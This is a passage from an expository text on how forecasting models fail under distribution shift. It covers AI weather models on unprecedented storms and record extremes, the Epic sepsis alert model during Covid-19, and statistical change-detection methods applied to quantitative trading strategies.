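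The 2026 tests follow each model for less than a year of new data and found no reliable profit in that time, so they can't show that a language model had a real skill and then lost it. That would take a longer record, in which the model forecasts well for some time after its cutoff, when it can't recall the outcomes, and then fails as conditions change.

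## Tests outside finance: storms and hospitals

An analyst could test how much a default model depends on past crises by removing 2008 from its training data and refitting it, but only a few other crises would be left to test it on. Weather researchers can run this kind of experiment properly because they have decades of global data and several very strong storms to test on every year. Hospitals provide a different kind of evidence. When Covid-19 arrived, nurses who received a model's warnings could see within weeks that something had changed.

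### Training without the strongest storms

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). One of the first, FourCastNet, takes 20 atmospheric variables and predicts their values six hours later. It then uses each prediction as the next input to forecast several days ahead.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the weather model FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data do not contain it. The researchers created one by withholding strong storms from the training data.

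The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed every snapshot from the 1979–2015 data with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This excluded roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the training data. As a control, they made a second training set of the same size by removing random snapshots and keeping all the strong storms. Two more sets each left out strong storms in only one ocean basin.

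They trained five models on each of these sets and five on the full data, 25 in all. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each model made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting conditions.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
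| A random quarter, keeping strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms throughout the tropics | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific only | Western Pacific storms intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic only | North Atlantic storms intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full data or the control set reached Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

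These models did even worse when the forecast began after a storm had already passed the 988 hPa limit. They predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the strengths in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

Standard scores did not reveal the problem. The models trained without strong storms predicted global weather, weaker storms and the paths of the strong storms about as well as the other models.

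Sun and colleagues tested only one fairly old model and one type of extreme weather because training 25 models was expensive. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way, but the experiment does not establish that.

### Similar cases elsewhere

A model interpolates when a new case lies among the cases it was trained on, and extrapolates when the case lies beyond them. With 20 variables at every point on the globe, it is hard to say which a forecast requires. The models trained without strong tropical storms still had plenty of training examples with pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms in the middle latitudes often get that low, but they had no examples of such pressures in tropical storms.

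Those examples did not help, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its winds strengthen as its pressure falls. Temperature differences between air masses drive a mid-latitude storm, which can have very low pressure but only light winds.

Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The models trained without strong Western Pacific storms forecast 3 of the 13 test storms there about as well as models trained on everything. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location, so a model could have learned that such storms occur only in certain places. The remaining shortfall may be due to having fewer examples, since the Western Pacific accounted for about half of the strong storms they had removed.

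*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) calls this second kind of success translocation. The paper studies the locally unprecedented rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. The AI model GraphCast predicted it well, possibly because it had trained on similar rainfall in other regions. An event can therefore be a record for one city but well within a global model's training distribution.

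A newer experiment partly conflicts with the cyclone result. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a model called StormGen on rainfall in southeast Texas (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*). They withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen generated 32 possible continuations of each withheld storm from its first hours of rain. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. This share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

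StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet. Its instructions included a setting for extreme storms, so it did not have to predict from the first hours that a storm would become extreme. The training data may also have contained storms as long as some of the withheld ones and others as intense, so that only the combination was new. The result shows that a learned model can produce plausible events beyond a boundary in its data, which is useful for planning flood defences, but it does not show that a model can predict when such an event is coming.

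### Record heat, cold and wind

Withholding data means retraining the model, which takes a lot of computing. An easier test is to check finished models on days that broke records. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast, which calculates the weather from equations of atmospheric motion. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that location and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can be counted many times because it can set records at neighbouring locations.

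Across all days, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES. On record-breaking days, HRES was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near it. The three AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, perhaps because they had trained on the same data.

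Part of this gap may come from how the AI models handle uncertainty. Training on squared error rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, which is cautious by design. Suppose temperatures typically differ from normal by 5°C, and a physical simulation is typically off by 2.5°C in either direction, whatever the actual temperature. Moving its forecasts 20% closer to normal would minimise the average squared error.

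| Typical error | Raw simulation | Shrunk forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 2.5°C | 2.2°C |
| Days 15°C above normal | 2.5°C | 3.6°C |

The shrunk forecast is more accurate overall but less accurate on the hottest days, although both forecasts contain the same information. Its underestimate grows steadily with the heat, from 3°C on a day 15°C above normal to 4°C on a day 20°C above normal. Errors that grow with the size of the record therefore don't by themselves show that a model can't extrapolate.

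Judging forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred has a related problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma. It favours forecasters who predict extremes too often, because their false alarms fall on days that the test leaves out. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms and compared the models after raising or lowering each one's forecasts so that it predicted records more or less often, and HRES still did better.

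In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result with a more flexible correction. For each location, they converted every model's forecasts into the best probabilities those forecasts could support, requiring only that a higher forecast imply higher temperatures. GraphCast then beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and forecast length they tested. But they fitted the conversion to the test year itself, which no forecaster could have done in advance. A conversion fitted only to the years that define the records would give every new record a probability of zero. They also describe a separate test on 2022 data in which HRES remained best at short range.

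Weather services increasingly rely on ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reported that Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke suspected AI ensembles would share the weakness of the single forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), the first large comparison for heat, suggests otherwise. It tested two AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based one over all land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles.

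Much of that gap comes from a known bias in the physics-based ensemble, since a simple statistical correction reduced its misses to 9–16%. The AI ensembles still gave better probabilities than the corrected version. The size of their advantage depends on what counts as the true temperature. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, two reconstructions of the same year, contain 622,799 and 795,818 record cases but share only 317,268. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of records, compared with 62–63% for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble.

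These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment. The temperatures in July 2022 were new for London, but a global model had trained on hotter days in many other places. Wessel and colleagues did not test whether translocation explains their result, and they accept that AI models may still extrapolate poorly.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI ensemble located cyclones more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 comparable storms in 2025, but still underestimated the strongest winds. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies and concludes, though on narrow evidence, that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better. The review formally covers only peer-reviewed work, so it may not reflect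 the newest ensemble results. For heat, at least, the gap between AI and physics-based models now looks much smaller than it did in April.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, offers a model that uses those records to warn staff which patients are at risk. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, so it did not adapt to the hospital that installed it.

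In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert level they examined, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The hospital stays predated the pandemic, so Covid-19 cannot explain the difference.

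*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests at other hospitals with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Overfitting alone is unlikely to explain the low scores, since the model reached 0.83 on new patients. Hospitals treat different patients, record different things and define sepsis in different ways, and any of these differences could weaken the model.

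Epic's second version, released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 stays in four health systems. Local training may have helped, but Epic also switched to a more flexible type of model, so the improvement can't be credited to either change alone. Most of the second version's alerts were still false.

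### The alerts of spring 2020

The University of Michigan paused the first version's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. Nurses had reported too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame a change in the patients. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had fevers caused by a virus. The hospital therefore faced covariate shift and concept shift together.

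Some of the extra alerts may have been medically reasonable, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But even accurate alerts can be a burden when a hospital has too few staff to respond. The decision to pause the alerts shows that they had stopped being useful, not necessarily that they had become less accurate.

Nurses could notice the change without waiting for an outcome because each alert went to a person who could examine the patient. Banks that used models to predict defaults in 2020 had to wait. Nurses could also notice the change from the number of alerts alone. If a ward normally gets ten alerts a day and they arrive independently, the daily count varies by about three, so a jump to 20 would stand out on the first day. By contrast, a fund that had a Sharpe ratio of 1 and loses its entire advantage may see nothing unusual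 for a year, because the standard error of one year's ratio is also about 1.

Missed cases are harder to notice than false alarms because nobody gets an alert about them. The same hospital needed a formal study of past records to show that the model was missing two thirds of its sepsis patients.

Slow changes are also easy to overlook in hospitals. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness to temporal dataset shift in clinical medicine* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. If the decline was gradual, false alarms rose by less than one per 100 patients each year, which nurses would have been unlikely to notice.

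### What carries over to markets

The cyclone experiment shows a weakness in the common safeguard of checking whether each input is still within its historical range. A global check of air pressure would have found nothing unusual in the storms that the models got wrong. Similarly, a fund could find inflation, interest rates and volatility all at familiar levels, even though the training data never contained that combination.

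The experiment also suggests that foreign or older data might help when the same process produced them. Cyclones in another ocean were useful for this reason, while mid-latitude storms with the same pressure were not. For quantitative stock funds, the credit crisis of 1998 was a similarly poor guide to August 2007. Meteorologists can select suitable examples because they know why the two kinds of storm differ. This is harder in finance, where investors often learn which process mattered only after they have lost money.

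Shared training data may be more dangerous in markets than in weather forecasting. When several funds make the same forecasting error, crowding makes their losses worse, whereas several weather models can underestimate the same heatwave without making it hotter.

The greatest difference between storms and markets is that storms obey fixed physical laws and do not react to forecasts, whereas trading on a price forecast moves the price. Patients fall somewhere in between. They do not compete with the model, but an alert can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness, so a correct warning may later look like a false alarm.

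Because physical laws are fixed, weather forecasters can simulate violent storms for training when the historical record contains too few. HRES also gives them an independent check on a learned model. Investors have no comparable equations for a market panic. FourCastNet failed on the strongest storms because its training data lacked examples of them, even though the physics had not changed. A market model can also lack examples of panics, and the relation it learned from its other examples may no longer hold.

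## How long it takes to detect that a market has changed

The nurses in Michigan could see within days, from the number of alerts, that something was wrong. A fund needs far more data to distinguish a market change from bad luck, and it may lose money while it collects that data.

Statisticians study this problem as sequential detection. Observations arrive one at a time, and after each one the analyst either sounds an alarm or keeps waiting. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, quote a popular definition of the aim: "the determination that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations". Requiring stronger evidence before sounding an alarm makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay, the time between a real change and the alarm.

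### Page's cumulative-sum test

The classic method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. Suppose observations follow the probability distribution *f* before a change and *g* after it. Each new observation *x* then supplies evidence of

*ℓ* = log(*g*(*x*)/*f*(*x*))

which is positive if *x* is more likely after the change than before it. The test adds up this evidence but never lets the total fall below zero:

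*Wₙ* = max(0, *Wₙ₋₁* + *ℓₙ*)

The alarm sounds when *W* reaches a threshold *h*. Raising *h* reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. *W* is not allowed to fall below zero, because otherwise ten good years would build up a large negative total that a real change would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a yearly volatility of 10% earns 10% a year above cash. An analyst wants to know if that return has dropped to zero. If returns follow a bell curve, a monthly return of *r* percent adds 0.1 × (0.417 − *r*) to the total evidence for a drop, where 0.417 is halfway between the old monthly average and zero. A 2% loss adds 0.24 and a 3% loss the next month adds another 0.34, but a 7% gain after that would return the total to zero.

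### Lorden's bound

How fast the total climbs after a real change depends on how different the two distributions are. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence per observation once the change has happened:

*D* = average of log(*g*(*x*)/*f*(*x*)) when *x* comes from *g*

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and one nat of evidence means the data are about 2.7 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old.

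In 1971 Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, showed that no test can do much better than

delay ≈ ln(γ)/*D*

where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms. Here "delay" is the average delay in the worst case. The result is an approximation that becomes accurate as false alarms become very rare. Page's test reaches the limit, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard, according to the short history in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026). His proof assumes independent observations and an analyst who knows both distributions.

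*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as the number of observations needed to collect enough information. A detector allowed one false alarm per γ observations must collect ln(γ) nats before it stops, and each observation supplies *D* nats. In that paper, which tries to detect when a language model starts to make things up, each token (a fragment of text) supplies about 3.5 nats, so a detector allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens needs only about 1.3 tokens.

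Suppose daily volatility doubles and returns follow a bell curve centred on zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old is ½(4 − 1 − ln 4), or 0.81 nats a day. If one false alarm a decade is acceptable, or one every 2,520 trading days, detection takes about ln(2,520)/0.81, or ten trading days. Quantitative hedge funds suffered their worst losses of August 2007 within three trading days.

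Ten days is optimistic because large moves also happen in calm markets. The estimate is longer if returns follow the fat-tailed curve used earlier for Goldman's 25-sigma days, Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. Doubling the scale of returns then yields only 0.26 nats of evidence a day, and the same formula gives about 30 trading days.

### How long a failed strategy goes unnoticed

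A change in average return is much harder to detect than a change in volatility. If a strategy's Sharpe ratio changes by *m*, its returns provide *m*²/2 nats of evidence a year. A fall from 1 to 0 provides half a nat a year, or 0.002 nats a day.

Lorden's formula would put the delay at 15.7 years, which is far too long. The approximation works only if a great deal of evidence could accumulate in the time between false alarms. In the volatility example, a decade of data after the change would supply about 2,000 nats, but here it would supply five. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) gives exact formulas for Page's test when the analyst watches returns continuously. With time in years, they are

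time between false alarms = (2/*m*²)(*eʰ* − *h* − 1)

delay = (2/*m*²)(*e*⁻*ʰ* + *h* − 1)

For a fall from 1 to 0, *m* is 1. One false alarm a decade requires *eʰ* − *h* − 1 = 5, which gives *h* ≈ 2.09. The delay is then 2 × (0.12 + 2.09 − 1), or about 2.4 years.

| Change in Sharpe ratio | One false alarm a year | One a decade | One a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 14.8 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
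| 1 to −1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 to 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

*Average delay in years, calculated from the formulas above.*

If the Sharpe ratio of a strategy run at 10% volatility falls from 1 to 0, the fund earns the same as cash on average, and in the 2.4 years it takes to detect the change, it misses about 24% that it expected to earn. If the ratio falls to −1, the fund loses 10% a year, or about 11% in the 1.1 years that detection takes.

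The last row helps explain why fast traders can adapt sooner. A strategy with a ratio of 4 makes money so regularly that its failure can be detected within about five months. Few strategies open to outside investors are that consistent.

When Page's test checks whether a fund's Sharpe ratio has fallen from 1 to −1, its running total is proportional to the fund's drawdown. A manager who closes every strategy at a fixed drawdown is therefore already using a version of the test. With 10% volatility and one false alarm a decade, the test raises an alarm when the fund is about 16% below its high, ignoring compounding. The 4.2% that US quantitative funds lost in the summer of 2025 would have been only about a quarter of the drawdown needed to trigger it.

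The formulas assume that returns are independent and follow a bell curve with constant volatility, and that the change is sudden and permanent. They also assume that *W* is at zero when the change comes, which is the worst case. A fund already in a drawdown would get its alarm sooner.

The least realistic assumption is that the analyst knows the strategy's Sharpe ratio before and after the change. Suppose the true ratio was always 0.5 but a backtest had put it at 1. A test set up to detect a fall from 1 to 0, with *h* at 2.09, would then give a false alarm every 4.4 years on average instead of every ten. The alarms would be more frequent because the strategy was worse than the backtest indicated, even though the market had not changed.

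A test designed for a range of possible distributions will generally perform worse than one designed for the correct pair of distributions before and after the change, according to *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009). But a test designed for the wrong pair can perform worse still. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) cites experiments with a related test in which ignoring uncertainty about the new distribution lengthened the detection delay by hundreds of percent.

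### Watching the inputs instead

Detecting a change from returns is slow, especially for a model that forecasts months ahead. The model's inputs are available immediately, but monitoring them cannot detect pure concept shift, like the flipped relation in the earlier worked example. Such a shift leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, so the distribution of anything calculated from them is also unchanged, including the model's forecasts and its confidence in them. For a detector that uses only these quantities, the divergence in Lorden's formula is zero and the delay is infinite.

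Experiments agree with the theory. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated pure concept shift in two kinds of risk data and tracked several warning signs that can be measured without knowing outcomes. None of them changed in any time window.

*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) points out that detectors that monitor a model's inputs also flag changes that don't harm its performance. If a fund starts trading more technology stocks, its model's inputs will change even if the model works equally well on those stocks.

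*What Changed?* (2026) finds that popular detectors based on a model's errors raise alarms even when only the inputs have shifted, and classify every alarm as a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes (concept shift). A fund that believed such an alarm might retrain a model that was still correct. The paper proposes a monitor that measures the two kinds of shift separately. The monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs on artificial data, but its true error rate could still be up to about 9%. It also needs outcomes to measure concept shift, so a fund would still have to wait for them.

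Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, tested whether predicted errors for individual stocks could be combined to identify the days on which a whole model did badly. The model ranked up to 100 US stocks with links to AI, and a second model used the inputs to predict how wrong each ranking would be. These predictions were somewhat useful for individual stocks, but combining them across the portfolio identified the bad days only slightly better than guessing (an AUC of about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing).

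A companion experiment with photographs separates the two kinds of shift more clearly. Sanderink combined the same kind of score over 10,000 images. The combined score detected corrupted images with an AUC of 0.955, but when only the images' correct labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.5. The stock result is harder to interpret because a hundred stocks that move together contain much less information than 10,000 separate photographs.

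Even when the inputs are new, common detectors can miss them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examine two popular approaches in image recognition. One measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images, and the other measures how unsure the model is about which known label to assign. Neither establishes whether the image came from a different distribution than the training data.

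For example, a network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly. A distance-based detector separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537. In a larger set of tests, uncertainty-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

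A familiar kind of photograph can cause the opposite error if it contains several objects, because the model is unsure of the label even though the training data include many like it. Larger models helped, but on a difficult test the largest still had an error of more than 5%, which no distance-based method could remove. More data from familiar classes can worsen methods that measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, because that uncertainty shrinks as the data grow.

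These tests used images and text, and they concern new classes of object more than changes in a numerical relation. But the warning still applies to a fund that uses a model's confidence as a safety check. Input monitoring remains useful in a crisis that changes both the inputs and their relation to the outcome, as long as nobody takes the absence of an alert as evidence that the model still works.

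### Bayesian and hidden-state methods

A Bayesian changepoint method calculates the probability that a change has already happened. Suppose daily volatility is 1% in calm markets and 2% in stressed ones, and the analyst expects a change about once in 250 days, which gives a starting probability of 0.4%. A 3% move is 14.6 times as likely in a stressed market as in a calm one, but because the starting probability is so low, the move raises the probability of a change to only about 6%. A 2% move the next day raises it to 12%, and another 3% move the day after raises it to 68%.

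Someone looking back three months later, after many more volatile days, would be much more confident that the change began with the first of those moves. Hidden-state models, which allow the market to switch back and forth between regimes, also date changes with more certainty in hindsight. Their charts of past regimes look clean partly because the usual calculation uses data from later days. A fair test must use only what the analyst knew on each date and fix the alarm threshold in advance.

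Pepelyshev and Polunchenko's case study does not meet that standard. They applied two tests to daily price changes of Host Hotels & Resorts, a US hotel owner, from 2000 to 2007. Page's test in effect tracks the most plausible date for a change. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for every possible date, much as a Bayesian with no prior opinion about the date would. Both detected an upturn in March 2003 about one day after it began.

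However, the researchers had already used the full price history to locate that upturn, and they set up both tests with the averages and volatilities from before and after it. They also allowed a false alarm about every seven trading days, so an alarm soon after any given date was likely whether or not anything had changed. The upturn moved the average daily price change by only a tenth of its standard deviation. For a shift that small, with one false alarm a decade, the formulas above give a delay of about 370 trading days, even for an analyst who knew both averages in advance.

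Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, used a hidden-state model to divide 25 years of data on ten stock indices into calm and crisis days. Poudel trained five kinds of model to predict the next day's direction from eight years of data, and tested them on the following two years. The analysis rests on a simple identity:

change in error rate = (new share of crisis days − old share) × (error rate in crisis − error rate in calm)

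If crisis days rise from 15% to 40% of all trading days, and a model's error rate is eight percentage points higher on those days, its overall error rate rises by two percentage points.

Poudel turned this into a penalty meant to indicate how much a model would deteriorate. The penalty had a correlation of 0.729 with the size of the change in error when it was calculated using the share of crisis days that actually followed. When it was calculated using only training data, the correlation was 0.084, which is indistinguishable from zero. Poudel concludes that regimes are obvious in hindsight but can't be seen in advance.

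The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated. The 0.729 correlation is partly arithmetic, because the penalty and the change in error both contain the change in the share of crisis days. Identifying regimes in hindsight is also easier than it sounds. A classifier told calm days from crisis days with more than 95% accuracy, but its inputs included volatility, which had also been used to define the two regimes. The near-zero correlation is more informative, but it comes from forecasting the mix of regimes over the next two years, which is harder than noticing that a crisis has begun.

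### Divergence methods and tests on outcomes

Noguer i Alonso (2025), in *Financial Information Theory*, detects regime changes using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the past year of S&P 500 returns and the year before. The method signals a new regime when the divergence is more than two standard deviations above its average. The average was 0.28 nats and the standard deviation 0.18, so the threshold was 0.64. The divergence exceeded 0.9 in both the 2008–2009 crisis and the pandemic, and Noguer i Alonso states that the rule identified every major disruption.

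This success appears to rely on hindsight. The paper reports a single average and standard deviation for 25 years that include both crises, but an analyst in 2007 would not have had those figures. It also doesn't report detection delays or the number of false alarms. Year-long windows make a fast response difficult because a month after a crash, only about a twelfth of the window reflects the new conditions.

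Much of the normal reading may also be noise. The method sorts about 252 daily returns into 50 bins. Two years of returns drawn from the same distribution would show a divergence of about 0.2 nats, by a standard approximation for well-filled bins.

Sanderink's stock study is closer to a fair test, because Sanderink fixed the rules on earlier data and then applied them to a final period of 14 months. The study also shows that volatility can be a poor warning sign. The model's rankings had almost no relation to later returns in 2024 and a slightly negative one in 2021, but volatility did not clearly signal either failure.

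An index of how well recent rankings had matched actual returns separated good days from bad with an AUC of 0.72 over the whole sample and 0.75 in the final period. A rule based on the VIX scored 0.45 and 0.50. Hidden-state features added nothing useful to the model that predicted errors.

The model forecast returns over 20 trading days, so the full result of each forecast was known only about a month later. Sanderink therefore applied Page's test to partial results, before the 20 days were over. For the breaks in the study, this gave an alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slower average of full results did.

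The evidence is limited because it comes from one simulated strategy on one group of stocks, and overlapping forecasts leave the equivalent of only about 14 independent observations in the final period. The stock-ranking model also missed its preset accuracy standard in that period, so it may have had little skill left to monitor.

### The cost of a false alarm

A fund that stops trading after a false alarm gives up the returns of a strategy that still works. Suppose a strategy with 10% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 1, but once a decade the ratio falls to −1. If the fund stays out of the market for six months after each false alarm, it misses a gain of 5% each time.

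| False alarms | Gains missed | Loss before the real alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 33% | 4% | 37% |
| One a decade | 5% | 11% | 16% |
| One a century | 0.5% | 22% | 22% |

*Approximate cost over ten years, using the delays for a fall from 1 to −1.*

The most sensitive alarm detects a real failure fastest but costs the most. An alarm that misfires once a decade does so about as often as the strategy fails, so roughly half of its alarms are false, and the manager can't tell which ones when they sound.

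In Sanderink's results, the alarm also reduced performance. With the alarm, the strategy traded only when the index of recent accuracy was high enough, and it held no positions on 47% of days. Its Sharpe ratio over the whole sample was 1.88, compared with 2.73 without the alarm. In the final period, the ratios were 0.93 and 1.65. The alarm reduced the worst drawdown in a crisis only from 7.4% to 6.7%. Making every position about 10% smaller would have reduced the drawdown by as much and left the Sharpe ratio unchanged.

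The alarm lowered returns even though Sanderink reports that 80% of the days it flagged were bad ones for the model. An alarm can be right about a model's accuracy most of the time and still lower the fund's returns, because missing a few very profitable days can outweigh avoiding many slightly bad ones. The VIX rule would have stopped the strategy in three profitable periods, one in 2019 and two in 2023.

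Reducing positions gradually did worse than stopping altogether. In the final period, its Sharpe ratio was −0.34, compared with 0.93 for the version that either traded fully or not at all. Sanderink attributes this to gradual reductions weakening the recovery after a loss.

The table above leaves out the loss from missing a rebound, because it assumes that returns after an alarm are no better than usual. After forced selling has pushed prices away from their normal level, the next returns may be unusually good, as they were on Friday, August 10, 2007, for funds that still held their positions. A drawdown alarm sounds when the fund is far below its high, which is often when a rebound is near. If a fund sells after a 16% fall and prices then recover half the loss, the false alarm costs the fund 8% in addition to the usual missed gains.

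Managers also can't rely on waiting for a rebound. Chinese funds rebounded in August 2026, then lost heavily again in October. Their managers could not have used a test that needed a year or more of data to tell whether to expect a rebound or more losses.

An alarm costs less if it prompts an investigation instead of a sale. Analysts can check whether the losses are concentrated in crowded stocks, whether the same signal still works in other markets, and whether company news explains the price moves. These checks can distinguish between explanations that fit the fund's returns equally well, but a heavily leveraged fund may have to sell before the checks are finished.

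## Attempts to build models that survive a change

A fund that cannot detect a change in time can try a model that loses less when one comes. Some researchers retrain models on recent data. Others fit a separate model to each regime, or have a system refrain from trading when its inputs seem unlike its training data. These methods can help when a change is slow or when new conditions resemble old ones. A fund also needs limits on what the model may do in a new kind of crisis.

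### Retraining on recent data

A fund can refit its model every month on a window of recent data, so that old regimes eventually drop out. The length of the window is hard to choose. According to a review by Capponi and colleagues, Pesaran and Timmermann showed in 2007 that including data from before a break biases the estimate, while using only data since the break makes it noisy.

Suppose a strategy's average monthly return suddenly changes by one percentage point, and returns in single months typically differ from the average by four points. An analyst who knows exactly when the change happened estimates the new average from *n* months after it and *m* months before it. The expected squared error is

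(*m*/(*m* + *n*))² + 16/(*m* + *n*)

where the first term is the bias from old data and the second is noise.

| Months since the change | New data only | Plus 2 old years | Plus 10 old years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

*Typical error in percentage points, the square root of the formula above.*

For the first eight months after a change, the analyst does best by using all the old data, despite knowing it is out of date. So even a fund that detected every change immediately would have to wait before it could fit a better model.

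Capponi and colleagues extend this reasoning to flexible models. They prove that a model's excess error is at most a constant times the sum of three parts:

misspecification + estimation error + drift

Misspecification is the error that remains because the chosen type of model is too simple. Estimation error comes from having too little data, and drift is the difference between the market in the training window and today's market. A more flexible model reduces misspecification but needs a longer window, which adds drift. There is also a proof that no method can avoid the error that drift causes in the worst case.

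Even slow drift can remove the advantage of a flexible model, as one of their examples shows. The true relation is a straight line whose slope keeps changing, plus a small wave of height *γ* that only the flexible model can fit. Ignoring constants, the flexible model has the lower error bound only if the slope changes by less than *γ*⁵ per period. Halving the height of the wave makes this limit 32 times smaller.

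Their practical method treats each combination of model type and window length as a candidate. It compares candidates in pairs on recent data, choosing how far back to look for each comparison, and eliminates the losers. They tested it on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016.

| Recession | Adaptive method | Best fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 2001 | 12.5% | 11.7% |
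| 2007–2009 | 4.1% | 3.9% |

*Share of variation in returns explained, compared with always forecasting zero.*

The best fixed window was short in the first recession and long in the other two. The adaptive method's main benefit is that it came close to the best fixed window in each recession, or beat it. Over the whole period, it raised the monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.30 to 0.33 without more trading. The gain is modest, and three recessions are a small sample. The method is also guaranteed only to perform close to the best candidate, which is little help when every candidate fails.

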